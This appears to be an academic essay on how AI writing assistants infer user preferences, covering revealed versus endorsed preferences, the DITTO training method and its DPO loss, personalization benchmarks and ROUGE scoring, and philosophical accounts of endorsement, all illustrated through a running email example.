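| Behavior | Option set | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing unaided | Everything the person could have written, though few alternatives came to mind | What the person can and usually does produce | No record of what the person considered and rejected |
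| Editing a draft | The draft, plus any change the person notices, can think of and has time for | That the person prefers a new wording to the old one | An unchanged phrase may have gone unnoticed |
| Choosing between versions | The versions on offer | That the person prefers one whole text to the others | No sign of which feature decided the matter |

Unaided writing gives a person the most options, and an observer learns the least from it about what the person thinks of any particular alternative. For each sentence, the writer considered perhaps two or three of the vast number they could have written instead. A rushed writer considers even fewer, uses whatever phrase comes first, makes more slips and leaves things out, so text written under pressure is good evidence of a person's defaults but poor evidence of their preferences. A system that has only unaided writing to learn from could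 give more weight to texts the person took time over.

If Rob edits a draft and changes "neglected to check" to "forgot to check", he has noticed the first phrase, thought of the second and preferred it enough to type it. Edits like this meet the conditions of revealed preference unusually well, and some algorithms learn from them.

The phrases that he leaves alone are much weaker evidence. Let *g* be how much better he would find the email after a change, and *k* the effort of making it, measured on the same scale. He makes the change only if he notices the phrase and

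*g* > *k*.

So when Rob leaves a phrase unchanged, he either liked it, didn't notice it, or disliked it too little to change it. Time pressure raises *k*, so when he is in a hurry he leaves more phrases that he dislikes. The edits he still makes are more informative, because he disliked those phrases enough to change them despite the hurry. A program that treats every accepted sentence as approval therefore makes its biggest mistakes when its user is busiest, which is also when many people most want help.

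Choosing between finished versions comes closest to the situation economists had in mind, because the options are few and the program has a complete record of them. But each option is a bundle of features that the writer has to accept or reject together. The email Rob sent had correct spelling, capitals, no exclamation marks and "sincerely apologize", and he may have picked it for the spelling alone. A person can also prefer a whole text while disliking parts of it, which makes it less puzzling that the 1,501 writers in the study preferred the AI's text but objected to many of its changes.

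Each of the five features in Rob's first email could be kept or changed, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible versions, and he saw three of them. A developer who wants to know his preference about the capitals should offer him two versions that differ only in the capitals.

The order of the options can matter too. Rubinstein and Salant discuss *satisficing*, in which a person goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one if none is. If a satisficing writer takes the second of three drafts, we can infer that the first was not good enough and the second was, but we learn nothing about the third, which the writer may never have read. If the writer takes the third, it could mean that none was good enough. Under time pressure, more people probably satisfice, and they probably also accept a lower standard. Rubinstein and Salant recommend that economists use information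 about order where they have it. A writing program has this information because it decides the order of the drafts.

An edit is usually the best of the three kinds of evidence about whether a person prefers a particular phrase. A choice between versions is nearly as good if they differ only in that phrase. Unaided writing is the least informative about preferences, but most people have far more of it than of edits or choices, which helps explain why developers rely on it.

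### When behavior misleads even a well-meaning system

The same issues come up in the debate over what AI systems in general should aim at. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six standards, ranging from literal instructions to moral values, and one of them is revealed preferences. He sees advantages in this standard because a system could respond in real time without waiting for instructions, the data are accessible, and welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly.

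One of his objections concerns *degeneracy*, the machine learning term for the fact that any observed behavior is optimal under many reward functions. Rob's lower case fits a reward function that favors the look of lower-case letters equally as well as one that favors fewer keystrokes. Both predict the same emails as long as Rob does the typing. But a program doesn't press keys, so when it does the writing, the first function still favors lower case and the second favors neither case. More emails typed by Rob in the same way would not distinguish the two functions.

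Gabriel also points out that behavior is a reliable guide only to choices people actually face, so it is not a reliable guide to what they would want in an emergency they haven't faced. Letters of condolence and resignation raise a similar problem in writing, because most people seldom write them but care about them a great deal. A system with four years of Rob's scheduling emails has almost no evidence of how he would want either kind of letter written.

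His deeper objection is that it isn't clear why revealed preferences should have any authority, since people make bad choices for many reasons. He gives three ways in which following them can go wrong:

- **People prefer things that harm them.** They may not know the consequences, they may be addicted, or they may give too much weight to the present. An angry reply sent at midnight is a familiar example in email.
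- **People have preferences about how others live or fare.** Some of these are malicious, and satisfying them would hurt someone else. A manager who is habitually rude to junior staff may be perfectly happy with a system that is rude to them for him.
- **People's preferences adapt to their circumstances.** Gabriel quotes Sen on people who have had little opportunity or hope and so become more easily reconciled to deprivation.

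The point about adaptation matters most for writing. Ana may keep her emails short and plain because, after years of struggling with English, she has given up on jokes and tactful qualifications. A system that copied her would treat this as her style. Someone with dyslexia who avoids words they can't spell may likewise appear to prefer a small vocabulary. The rude manager's behavior shows accurately enough what he wants, so the problem in his case is whether a system should help him get it.

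Gabriel also considers the preferences people would have if they were informed and rational. He warns that a system using them would have to apply a corrective filter to what it observes, so it would no longer rely on observation alone.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that revealed preference can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

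Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model divides a user of an online platform into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. If an item such as a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. The researchers stipulate that the thoughtful self's preferences are the user's actual ones. Without an impulsive self, longer visits would mean happier users, and a platform could safely maximize the time people spend on it.

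Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the thoughtful self wants five items per visit on average. Each is worth 2 to the user and takes time that would be worth 1 elsewhere. If half of all items trigger the impulse to continue, the user sees an average of one unwanted item before the thoughtful self can end the visit. The average visit then lasts six items and is worth 5 × (2 − 1) − 1 = 4. If nine items in ten trigger the impulse, the average number of unwanted items rises to nine, so the average visit lasts 14 items and is worth 5 − 9 = −4. The platform records much longer visits, but the user would have been better off staying away. A user who foresees this will stay away, which is how the model accounts for heavy users who suddenly quit.

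Kleinberg and colleagues were writing about media consumption, but a writing assistant tuned to raise the share of suggestions people accept could go wrong in a similar way. "I wanted to sincerely apologize" looks polished at a glance. If hurried users accept phrases like that, the assistant will offer more of them, and both its acceptance rate and the number of emails people regret will rise.

"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" allows that some impulsive choices are not mistakes. It compares content to food that a host serves to guests, who may regret finishing a refilled bowl of chips but not a refilled bowl of salad. It recommends that platforms work out which content is like salad and which is like chips. Spelling corrections are probably like salad, because people who accept them without thinking seldom regret it, but changes of tone are riskier.

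Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that the thoughtful self's preferences should take priority, so their model does not explain why they should. Someone could reply that Rob's judgment between meetings was as much his own as his wince the next day, and was better informed about how much time the email deserved.

### The case for trusting behavior

People can also be wrong about themselves when they reflect, and their behavior sometimes predicts their choices better than their own account does. The best evidence of this for writing assistants is *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and MIT.

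The study used 16 short scenarios, written with the help of GPT-5, in which a project manager has to answer an email. The scenarios covered every combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, whether the reply would take much effort, whether the sender was important, and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios, for 750 comparisons in all, and picked the scenario in each pair where they would rather have an AI draft the reply. Afterwards they ranked the four features by how much each had mattered to them.

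The researchers used the comparisons to score how strongly people wanted help with each scenario. They then measured each feature's rank correlation with these scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.597 for effort and about zero for urgency. But participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06, ahead of effort at 2.18. Urgency came up in about 20 percent of the explanations they gave as they made individual choices, compared with 66 percent in the survey at the end.

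Lai and colleagues suggest two reasons. Urgent emails come to mind easily because they are stressful, and wanting help with time-sensitive emails sounds more professional than wanting to avoid mental effort.

They also tested how well simple rules could predict the choices. A rule that weighted the four features according to people's choices was right 61.3 percent of the time. One that weighted them equally was right 58.9 percent of the time, and one that weighted them as people had ranked them was right 57.7 percent of the time. A developer who relied on people's rankings would therefore have predicted their choices slightly less accurately than one who gave every feature equal weight.

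The differences are small. The gap between the stated and behavioral rules is about 27 of 750 comparisons, and the behavioral weights came from the same participants' choices, which gave that rule an advantage. The average ranks of urgency and effort were also nearly tied, so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a "complete preference inversion". The behavior was also hypothetical, since participants said which imaginary email they would want help with and didn't send anything.

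The study is also limited to when people want help, and doesn't directly address what style they want. Its main finding could plausibly apply to style, though, because people who misjudge why they want a draft may also misjudge how formal they are or how often they apologize. Lai and colleagues recommend that systems learn from which suggestions people accept, how long they deliberate and how often they override the program. Deliberation time would be especially useful because it gives some indication of whether the person considered alternatives. The researchers also recommend showing users what their behavior reveals, which would let Rob find out about "just wanted to" and decide what he thinks of it.

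The participants, however, were wrong about what caused their choices, which doesn't mean that people are wrong about whether they like a particular sentence. Rob could be mistaken about why he sent the formal email and still be right that "sincerely apologize" sounds nothing like him. Asking him to rate his own formality on a settings page relies on the kind of self-knowledge the participants lacked, whereas showing him the sentence and asking whether he would sign it doesn't require that self-knowledge.

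## The assumption that a writing sample shows what the user wants

Most writing systems start from *demonstrations*, texts that the user has written or finalized and supplied as examples of what to produce. Few ask Rob whether he would sign a particular sentence. It makes sense to learn from demonstrations, since they are often the best evidence a system has of how Rob writes. But some training methods, and many tests for comparing methods, also assume that a user's own text is better than anything a model could write in its place.

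### How DITTO learns from a few emails

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a training method openly based on this assumption. DITTO adapts a model to one person using fewer than ten demonstrations, which can be texts the person wrote from scratch, drafts they edited, or earlier outputs they liked.

Developers usually teach a model what people prefer by showing them pairs of texts and recording which one they pick. This can take thousands of pairs, and hardly anyone would label that many emails for the sake of a writing assistant. DITTO therefore makes up the pairs itself:

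1. The program fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations, but stops early so that the model doesn't simply memorize them.
2. It gives the model the prompt for each demonstration, such as "apologize to Marta for missing the call", and has it generate ten new texts.
3. It ranks the demonstrations first, the current model's texts second, and the texts of earlier versions of the model below those, with the oldest last. It then draws pairs from this ranking and labels the higher text in each pair as the preferred one.
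4. It trains the model on these pairs, and goes back to step 2 after every ten updates.

Seventy percent of the pairs contain a demonstration and a text from the current model, 20 percent a demonstration and a text from an earlier version, and 10 percent texts from two versions of the model. The user's own text therefore appears in nine pairs out of ten and is always treated as the preferred one, although nobody has compared the two texts.

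The training in step 4 uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible:

*L* = −E[log σ(*m*)], where

*m* = α log(π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)) − α log(π(*l*) / π₀(*l*)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *w*, *l* | The text labeled as preferred (the winner) and the other text in the pair (the loser), both written for the same prompt |
| π(*w*), π(*l*) | The probability that the model in training gives each text |
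| π₀(*w*), π₀(*l*) | The probability that a reference model gives each text. The reference is a copy of the model made after step 1, and it stays fixed |
| log | The natural logarithm |
| α | A constant that sets how much a change in probability counts. Shaikh and colleagues used 0.05 |
| *m* | The margin, which grows as the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely than they were under the reference |
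| σ | The logistic function, σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), which turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1 |
| E | The average over all pairs |

Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the demonstrations more likely. DPO also makes the model's own texts less likely, which helps remove the generic style that users complain about.

### What happens to a misspelling

Suppose Rob gives DITTO his first email to Marta, which contains this sentence:

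> i definately had it down for 10 but didnt check the time zone.

For the same prompt, the model generates an email with this one:

> I definitely had it down for 10 but neglected to check the time zone.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each sentence as a whole text, with Rob's as *w* and the model's as *l*. Before the first update, the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0 and *m* = 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Training then makes Rob's sentence more likely and the model's less likely, so that, with made-up numbers, the first term of *m* is 1.2 and the second is −0.8. The margin *m* is now 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2. Since σ(2) = 0.881, the loss falls to −log 0.881 = 0.127.

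The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. (Models work with pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.) A small increase in the log-probability of any word in Rob's sentence lowers the loss at the rate ασ(−*m*), which is 0.025 at margin 0 and about 0.006 at margin 2. This rate is the same for the misspelled "definately" as for "check", because the formula doesn't weight words differently.

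Rob's sentence differs from the model's in its lower-case "i", its two misspellings, and its plain "didnt check" instead of "neglected to check". He would correct the spelling but keep the lower case and the plain verb. The update makes all of these features more likely, including the misspellings.

The problem gets worse as the model improves. Suppose that it eventually generates the version Rob endorses:

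> i definitely had it down for 10 but didn't check the time zone.

DITTO still labels this sentence as the loser. The pair now differs only in the two misspellings, so the model can learn nothing else from it. As the model gets closer to what Rob would endorse, more of what it learns is things he would correct.

Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking holds only on average, so some individual pairs will be ranked the wrong way round. Across thousands of demonstrations, the correct spellings would outnumber an occasional slip, but when there are only four emails, a single slip affects a quarter of them. If the mistake comes from a gap in skill, more emails don't help. The win rates that Shaikh and colleagues report don't show whether a model trained this way would misspell words in a new email.

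### Whether a system can write better than its demonstrations

DITTO's ranking follows from its definition of an expert. A *policy* is anything that assigns a probability to each possible text, so both Rob and the model count as policies. The reward function *r* represents what one particular person wants. Shaikh and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from an "expert" policy, defined as the one whose texts have the highest expected reward. If Rob is the expert, no model's texts can have a higher expected reward than his.

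Yet the DITTO paper also proves a result (Lemma 3.1) about when the trained model does better than the demonstrator. It offers this result as one reason DITTO outperforms ordinary fine-tuning, which only mimics the demonstrations. The lemma and the earlier claim can't both be true of the same reward function, and the derivation shows why.

Let *V*(π) be the expected reward of the texts that a policy π produces. The training aims for a high expected reward without moving too far from the reference model, so it maximizes

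*J*(π) = *V*(π) − α*D*(π ‖ π₀),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single prompt, the best policy by this standard is

π⋆(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/α) / *Z*,

where *y* is any text and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = α log(π⋆(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + α log *Z*.

Substituting this into *J* cancels π₀ and leaves *J*(π) = α log *Z* − α*D*(π ‖ π⋆). The divergence is zero when π is π⋆ itself, so α log *Z* must equal *J*(π⋆), and therefore

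*J*(π) = *J*(π⋆) − α*D*(π ‖ π⋆).

Now let π̂ be the model that DITTO produces. Its expected reward is *J*(π̂) + α*D*(π̂ ‖ π₀), or

*V*(π̂) = *J*(π⋆) − α*D*(π̂ ‖ π⋆) + α*D*(π̂ ‖ π₀).

If *v* is the average reward of the demonstrations, the model surpasses them when *V*(π̂) > *v*. Rearranging gives the lemma's condition:

*J*(π⋆) − *v* > α*D*(π̂ ‖ π⋆) − α*D*(π̂ ‖ π₀).

With several prompts, the same steps work after averaging over them. They also work in reverse, so the left side minus the right side is always exactly *V*(π̂) − *v*. The condition is therefore another way of stating that the model does better than the demonstrations. If the demonstrator already has the highest expected reward, *V*(π̂) can't exceed *v* in expectation, and the condition fails for every possible model. (A handful of demonstrations might by bad luck be worse than the demonstrator's average, and a model could surpass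 those.)

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose Rob's email has only two possible versions, and he gives the correctly spelled one a reward of 1 and the misspelled one a reward of 0. The reference model writes each half the time, and α is 0.5. Then π⋆ spells correctly 88 percent of the time, and *J*(π⋆) is 0.717. If the trained model spells correctly 80 percent of the time, the right side of the condition is −0.083.

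If Rob spells correctly 60 percent of the time, the left side is 0.717 − 0.6 = 0.117. The condition holds, and the two sides differ by 0.2, the gap between 80 and 60 percent. If Rob always spells correctly, the left side is −0.283 and the condition fails. No other model could meet the condition either, because Rob already gets the maximum reward.

A model can therefore improve on Rob only if his habits fall short of his own reward function. If the reward is similarity to his habitual writing, the ranking is right, but the model has nothing to improve. If the reward is what he would endorse, the model can improve on him, but some of his demonstrations should no longer be ranked first. The lemma also doesn't explain how a model would learn to spell better than Rob from pairs that rank his misspellings first. The lemma depends on how close the model gets to π⋆, which nobody can measure without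 knowing the reward.

The comparisons between versions of the model could help in principle. If later versions are better than earlier ones because they are plainer, a system might infer that plainness is good and write more plainly than the demonstrations. But it could extrapolate Rob's tics in the same way. His emails have more exclamation marks than the model's early samples, so the system could use three where he uses two. Some players in the imitation game noticed this kind of exaggeration.

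The ranking is a reasonable approximation when the model starts out generic and its user writes well, but a poor one for users who prefer the model's text, as the 1,501 writers routinely did.

### What DITTO's users preferred

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 16 people recruited through Twitter, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting language models. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks and wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks, giving the system four in all. The other two tasks were the test. Five methods each wrote an email for each test task, and participants compared every pair of emails without knowing which method wrote which. They picked the email they preferred, which may not have been the one that sounded most like them.

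| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 55.5% |
| Few-shot prompting: GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| Zero-shot prompting: GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

Each method was in 128 comparisons, so DITTO won 88 and zero-shot GPT-4 won 35. GPT-4 is now an old model, but it was much more capable than Mistral 7B, the small model that DITTO adapted. The study had only sixteen participants, and they were unusually experienced, but the result is still good evidence that a few demonstrations can help a model write emails that people prefer.

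It is much weaker evidence that people want their unaided habits copied, because participants probably had help with most of the demonstrations. They saw a GPT-4 draft for each training task and could edit it or ignore it. The normalized edit distance between the draft and the finished demonstration averaged 0.43. This measure is based on how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and is 0 for identical texts. A typical demonstration therefore kept a good deal of GPT-4's wording.

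Two examples show how much this varied. One participant threw out a polite draft about the film *Inception* and wrote an email that had the subject line "WTF even happens in Tenet?" and spelled "anyways" as "N-E-WAYZ". The spelling looks deliberate, and a system that corrected it would spoil the joke. Another participant cut most of a long request to a professor but kept GPT-4's subject line word for word. A system that learned from the second email would treat the subject line as that person's own style, although the participant may not have bothered to change it.

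Participants may have preferred DITTO simply because it dropped stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well", and not because it picked up their own phrases. Words that GPT-4 used much more often than DITTO tended to come from these stock phrases. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one model on a person's unaided emails and another on the same emails with the slips corrected, then ask the person which model's emails they would send.

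Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with choices. One person supplied four demonstrations and then labeled 500 pairs of texts from the base model. Training on the 500 choices worked less well than using DITTO with the four demonstrations. This result favors demonstrations, though it comes from a single person. Someone who writes or edits a text can supply wording that none of the options contain.

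### Benchmarks that use the user's text as the answer

The usual *benchmarks* for personalized writing, the standard tests researchers use to compare methods, rest on the same assumption. Researchers typically hide something a person wrote and have a system write it from a short description and the person's other texts. They score the system by how closely its output resembles the hidden text, which they call the *reference*.

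Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) introduced *LaMP*, one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind. Three of its seven tasks involve classification, such as predicting how many stars someone will give a product. The other four involve writing news headlines, titles of academic papers, email subject lines or tweets. Salemi and colleagues describe a user's profile as past outputs "produced by or approved by the user". This definition includes text that a user produced without approving of it, such as Rob's "definately".

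The benchmark rewards matching the user's original text, most clearly in the tweet task. According to *PROPER* (2025), the system receives a normalized version of a tweet and has to produce the original. In an example from *Context Steering* (2024), the system receives "I'm currently enjoying the album 'Listen to Eason Chan.'" and 24 of the user's past tweets. If the original tweet had a typo, a system could get full marks only by reproducing it.

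Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *LongLaMP*, extended the idea to longer texts: emails, abstracts of academic papers, product reviews and Reddit posts. They state that the main goal is to make the system's output as similar as possible to the user's "expected output". In practice, this is what the user wrote, which they also call the "ground-truth text". These terms can't describe a case in which the user expected something better than what they wrote.

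Both benchmarks measure similarity with ROUGE, a set of scores that count matching words. If the system's text has *a* words, the reference has *b*, and they share *c*, the usual version of ROUGE-1 is

ROUGE-1 = 2*c* / (*a* + *b*).

ROUGE-L does the same with the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. LongLaMP adds METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms. In 2026, *Less Is Personal* still used ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L to evaluate a method on LaMP's writing tasks, and so did *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, with one reference text per example.

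The next table applies ROUGE-1 to Rob's sentence about the time zone, with his original as the reference. The standard program ignores capitals and punctuation, and splits "didn't" into two words at the apostrophe. It can also strip word endings before comparing words, but "definately" and "definitely" still don't match.

| System's sentence | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
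| i definately had it down for 10 but didnt check the time zone. | 13 | 1.00 |
| I definately had it down for 10, but didnt check the time zone! | 13 | 1.00 |
| i definitely had it down for 10 but didn't check the time zone. | 11 | 0.81 |
| I had it scheduled for 10 but neglected to check the time zone. | 10 | 0.77 |

Correcting the spelling lowers the ROUGE score almost as much as making the sentence sound like a letter from a bank. The capital letter and the exclamation mark don't affect the score, although the lower case is one of the habits Rob wants to keep. A system's score would also fall if it left out "just wanted to", put the request before the apology, or wrote an email that was half as long and just as friendly.

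Correcting one misspelling matters much less in a long text. In a 300-word review, it lowers ROUGE-1 by about 0.003 if the misspelled word would otherwise have matched. But the differences between methods can be just as small. When Wu and colleagues tested PrefReward on LongLaMP's reviews in 2026, it scored 0.3161 on ROUGE-1 with Llama 2, while the same model with none of the user's writing scored 0.3139. The gap was much larger, at 0.3387 to 0.2603, with a second model that they had trained on example prompts and target texts. PrefReward's own score and the benchmark's both measure similarity to what the user has written, so neither could show that a user wants to write differently.

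### What changes when a model does the judging

Many researchers now accept that counting matching words is a crude way to compare texts. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) replaces LongLaMP's ROUGE scores with a language model as evaluator, because word matching often misses finer similarities in long texts. A model can detect that two differently worded sentences have the same tone, but the output may still be judged by how closely it resembles what the user wrote.

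*Think-While-Generating* (2025) has GPT-4o-mini score each text from 1 to 5, based only on how well it agrees with "the user's real response". A text gets the top score if it conveys that response's ideas, structure and style with only minor changes. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) gives GPT-5 the user's past texts and the reference, and has it infer "style, preferences, and writing habits" from them. GPT-5's overall score is based on how likely it is that the user wrote the text. That works for a test of impersonation, but Rob can prefer an email that he probably wouldn't have written.

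Shaikh and colleagues also evaluated DITTO this way before the user study. They trained models on seven texts by each of 20 authors, then showed GPT-4 two outputs alongside another text by the same author. Models had written both outputs, but GPT-4 had to pick the one written by the author, judging by similarity. DITTO won 77 percent of these comparisons on average. In a separate check with pairs of human texts, GPT-4 identified the right author about 82 percent of the time. This suggests it can measure similarity fairly well, but it wasn't judging which output the author would rather have sent.

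*MIRROR* (2026) partly separates the two questions. One of its scores rates the quality of a text without a reference, since several different outputs may be valid, and another rates how well the text preserves the content and style of a reference, which here would be what Rob wrote. A system could score well on quality without repeating Rob's wording. But the quality score covers general virtues such as coherence and fluency, and neither score measures whether Rob would approve of the text's style.

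### Criticism of the metrics

Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well common metrics detect style in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*. They gave each metric a text by one author and two other texts, then checked whether it gave a higher score to the text that should be closer in style. The 636 test cases came from eight sources, including emails, blogs, lyrics and news articles. In the easiest version, the text that should score lower was by a different author and of a different kind, while in a harder version it was by a different author but of the same kind. In the third version, a model wrote both texts for the same request, one with a sample of the author's writing and one without. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50.

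| Metric | Different author, different kind of text | Different author, same kind of text | Model's texts with and without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1 | 80.7 | 67.8 |
| StyleDistance, a style embedding | 92.6 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| ROUGE-1 | 85.8 | 69.5 | 61.3 |
| METEOR | 78.3 | 65.4 | 54.7 |

The last column is the closest to what developers need to know, which is whether personalization changed a model's output. Even the best metric was wrong about a third of the time. Some of those errors may come from the outputs rather than the metrics, since a model that receives a sample doesn't always imitate it successfully. Jangra and colleagues read the outputs and found that they often lacked the writers' ellipses, unusual capitals and slang. Combining several metrics helped the weaker ones, but the best combination was not reliably better than GPT-4.1 alone.

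Jangra and colleagues tested whether the metrics measure similarity of style, so a metric could pass their test perfectly and still reward the misspelling "definately". They note that their task doesn't fully capture the first-person perspective, and a small study of human judges suggests why this matters. The judges agreed at a rate of 0.78 about content and 0.64 about style, but only 0.40 about copy-editing, which concerned how useful the text was. If outsiders can't agree on whether a text is useful, their judgments are a poor substitute for the user's.

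*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that similarity scores can't capture a user's subjective preferences or account for the different texts that might suit them. It adds that human annotators don't solve the problem, because they have no direct access to the user's preferences. Its solution is to learn criteria for each user from that user's behavior. This allows for more than one good text, but criteria learned from Rob's old emails would still treat his habits as his preferences.

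*PREF* (2025) uses no reference texts. A language model judges each text against a list of criteria that combines general quality with what is known about the user. This removes the penalty for departing from what the user wrote, but the difficulty is then in the criteria, which would have to specify that Rob wants lower case for Marta and correct spelling for everyone.

### The case for using real text

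The best defense of these benchmarks is that nothing else is available at that scale. LongLaMP tests systems on more than 1,800 product reviews by people who were not in its training data. Nobody recorded which versions those people would have endorsed, and it would be hard to find them now and ask. At least they wrote the reviews for a real purpose. *PREF* argues that collecting user ratings for every new version of a system would be impractical, whereas a fixed reference can be reused without collecting more data and gives every research team the same test.

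Without a reference, an evaluator could also start to apply its own standard of good writing and reward a system for making everyone sound polished. Rob's actual email is evidence that he doesn't write like a bank, and an evaluator that ignored it might give a higher score to the version he regretted.

The task also affects how well a reference represents endorsed text. Researchers usually revise an abstract several times before publishing it, so the final version is probably close to what they would endorse, although co-authors may have written part of it. A tweet may have taken ten seconds to write, but the benchmarks score it the same way as an abstract.

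These points justify using what people wrote as evidence, but not treating it as the best possible answer. We can't assume that the version a user would endorse matches the text in the data just because the data doesn't include that version. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* describes the standard metrics but also observes that only the target user can accurately tell whether a text fits their preferences and needs.

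Researchers could ask a few hundred people to revise their own reference texts some days after writing them, then score each system against both versions. This would take less work than asking every user about every output. When Rob's original sentence is the reference, an exact copy scores 1.00 and the corrected sentence scores 0.81. When his revision is the reference, the two scores swap and the formal sentence's score drops to 0.74.

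## Endorsed preference and the writer one would like to be

A revision that someone makes a few days later is better evidence of the text they endorse than the first draft is, but it isn't conclusive. Rob might put "just wanted to" back out of habit, or write like a bank because a manager once told him to. Whether he endorses the result depends on what endorsement involves, and philosophers and psychologists offer at least three accounts of that.

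### Three accounts applied to one tic

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug, want to stay off it, and want the second desire to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this last desire a *second-order volition*. Because of it, the addict sides with his desire to stay off the drug, even on days when he takes it.

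Frankfurt's account is about desires, and nobody desires the words "just wanted to", so applying it to Rob's tic requires first finding the desire behind the phrase. He probably types it because he doesn't want to impose on people. If he would rather this desire didn't shape his apologies, he rejects the phrase. If he doesn't mind either way, he neither endorses nor rejects it, and Frankfurt would call him a *wanton* in this respect, meaning someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. If the phrase is a pure reflex with no desire behind it, Frankfurt's account doesn't apply.

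On the *informed-preference view*, the preferences that count are those a person would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. For Rob, those facts include how often he uses the phrase and how different readers react to it. He might drop it when writing to Marta, who would rather he got to the point, but keep it in a request to someone he barely knows.

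Peter Railton refined this idea in *Facts and Values* (1986). He considers what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person in their actual situation. A Rob who knew everything about English prose might write exquisite emails, but an exquisite email about a time zone would baffle Marta. On Railton's version, Rob's endorsed text is the email that this expert Rob would advise the real Rob to send.

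In *Self-Discrepancy* (1987), the psychologist E. Tory Higgins distinguishes the *actual self* (the qualities a person believes they have) from the *ideal self* (the qualities they would like to have) and the *ought self* (the qualities they believe they have a duty to have). People also keep in mind other people's standards for them, such as a parent's hopes or a manager's demands.

The next table applies the three accounts to "just wanted to", with invented answers for Rob. Higgins has two rows because his account has two standards.

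| Account | Question about the phrase | Rob's answer | His new opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Does he want his wish not to impose to shape his apologies? | No, he wants to be able to say sorry plainly | "sorry for missing the call" |
| Informed preference | Would he keep it if he knew how often he uses it and how Marta takes it? | Not with Marta | "sorry for missing the call" |
| Higgins's ideal self | Would the writer he hopes to be use it? | No, that writer is warm and direct | "sorry for missing the call" |
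| Higgins's ought self | Would the writer he thinks he should be use it? | No, that writer is a serious professional | "I apologize for missing our call" |

Rob drops the phrase in every row but doesn't always replace it with the same thing. A program that has learned only that he dislikes "just wanted to" still can't determine how to begin the email.

### Feeling that one ought to sound formal

Suppose the manager in Rob's first job told him his emails were too chatty. Years later he still feels uneasy when he sends something in lower case, though he doesn't want to sound formal and rather dislikes people who do. He feels he ought to write formally, but would rather not feel that way.

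In Higgins's terms, Rob's ideal self conflicts with his ought self here. On Frankfurt's account, Rob doesn't endorse formality, because he has an urge to be formal and an urge to sound like himself, and he wants the second to win. On the informed-preference view, the answer depends on whether the people he works with now mind the lower case. If none of them do, he would probably stop feeling bound by the old rule once he knew that. If his clients do, he might accept the rule for them and drop it for Marta.

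The accounts can also disagree when no manager is involved. A woman might soften every request because she wants to be considerate, and be glad that this desire governs how she writes. She endorses the softening by Frankfurt's test but not by Brandt's, because she would be mortified to learn that her colleagues take it as a sign that she is unsure of herself.

Higgins predicted that people who fall short of their own ideals feel disappointed, while those who fall short of what they think they ought to be feel guilty and uneasy. Later studies have not always separated the two so clearly, but the distinction helps in interpreting a writer's discomfort with his own text. When Rob winced at the formal email, he was disappointed to have sounded like a bank. He also feels uneasy about writing in lower case, and a program that treated all discomfort as a request for change would respond to that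 unease by making his writing more formal.

Endorsed text is closest to the informed-preference view because it depends on informed reflection. The ideal self matters because people who reflect on a text consider, among other things, how it presents them. An ought should count only if the writer still accepts it after thinking about where it came from.

### The argument for writing what the user would endorse

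The case for the endorsed target has five premises:

1. People often write worse than they would like to, because of haste, habit or limited skill.
2. They don't want a system to reproduce these failings if it can do better.
3. A text in someone's name should meet the standards of the person who has to answer for it.
4. Informed reflection is the best guide to those standards.
5. A system can find out the result of that reflection well enough to act on it.

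If all five claims are true, the system should write what the user would endorse. The first is hard to deny, since even Orwell caught himself committing the faults he was attacking.

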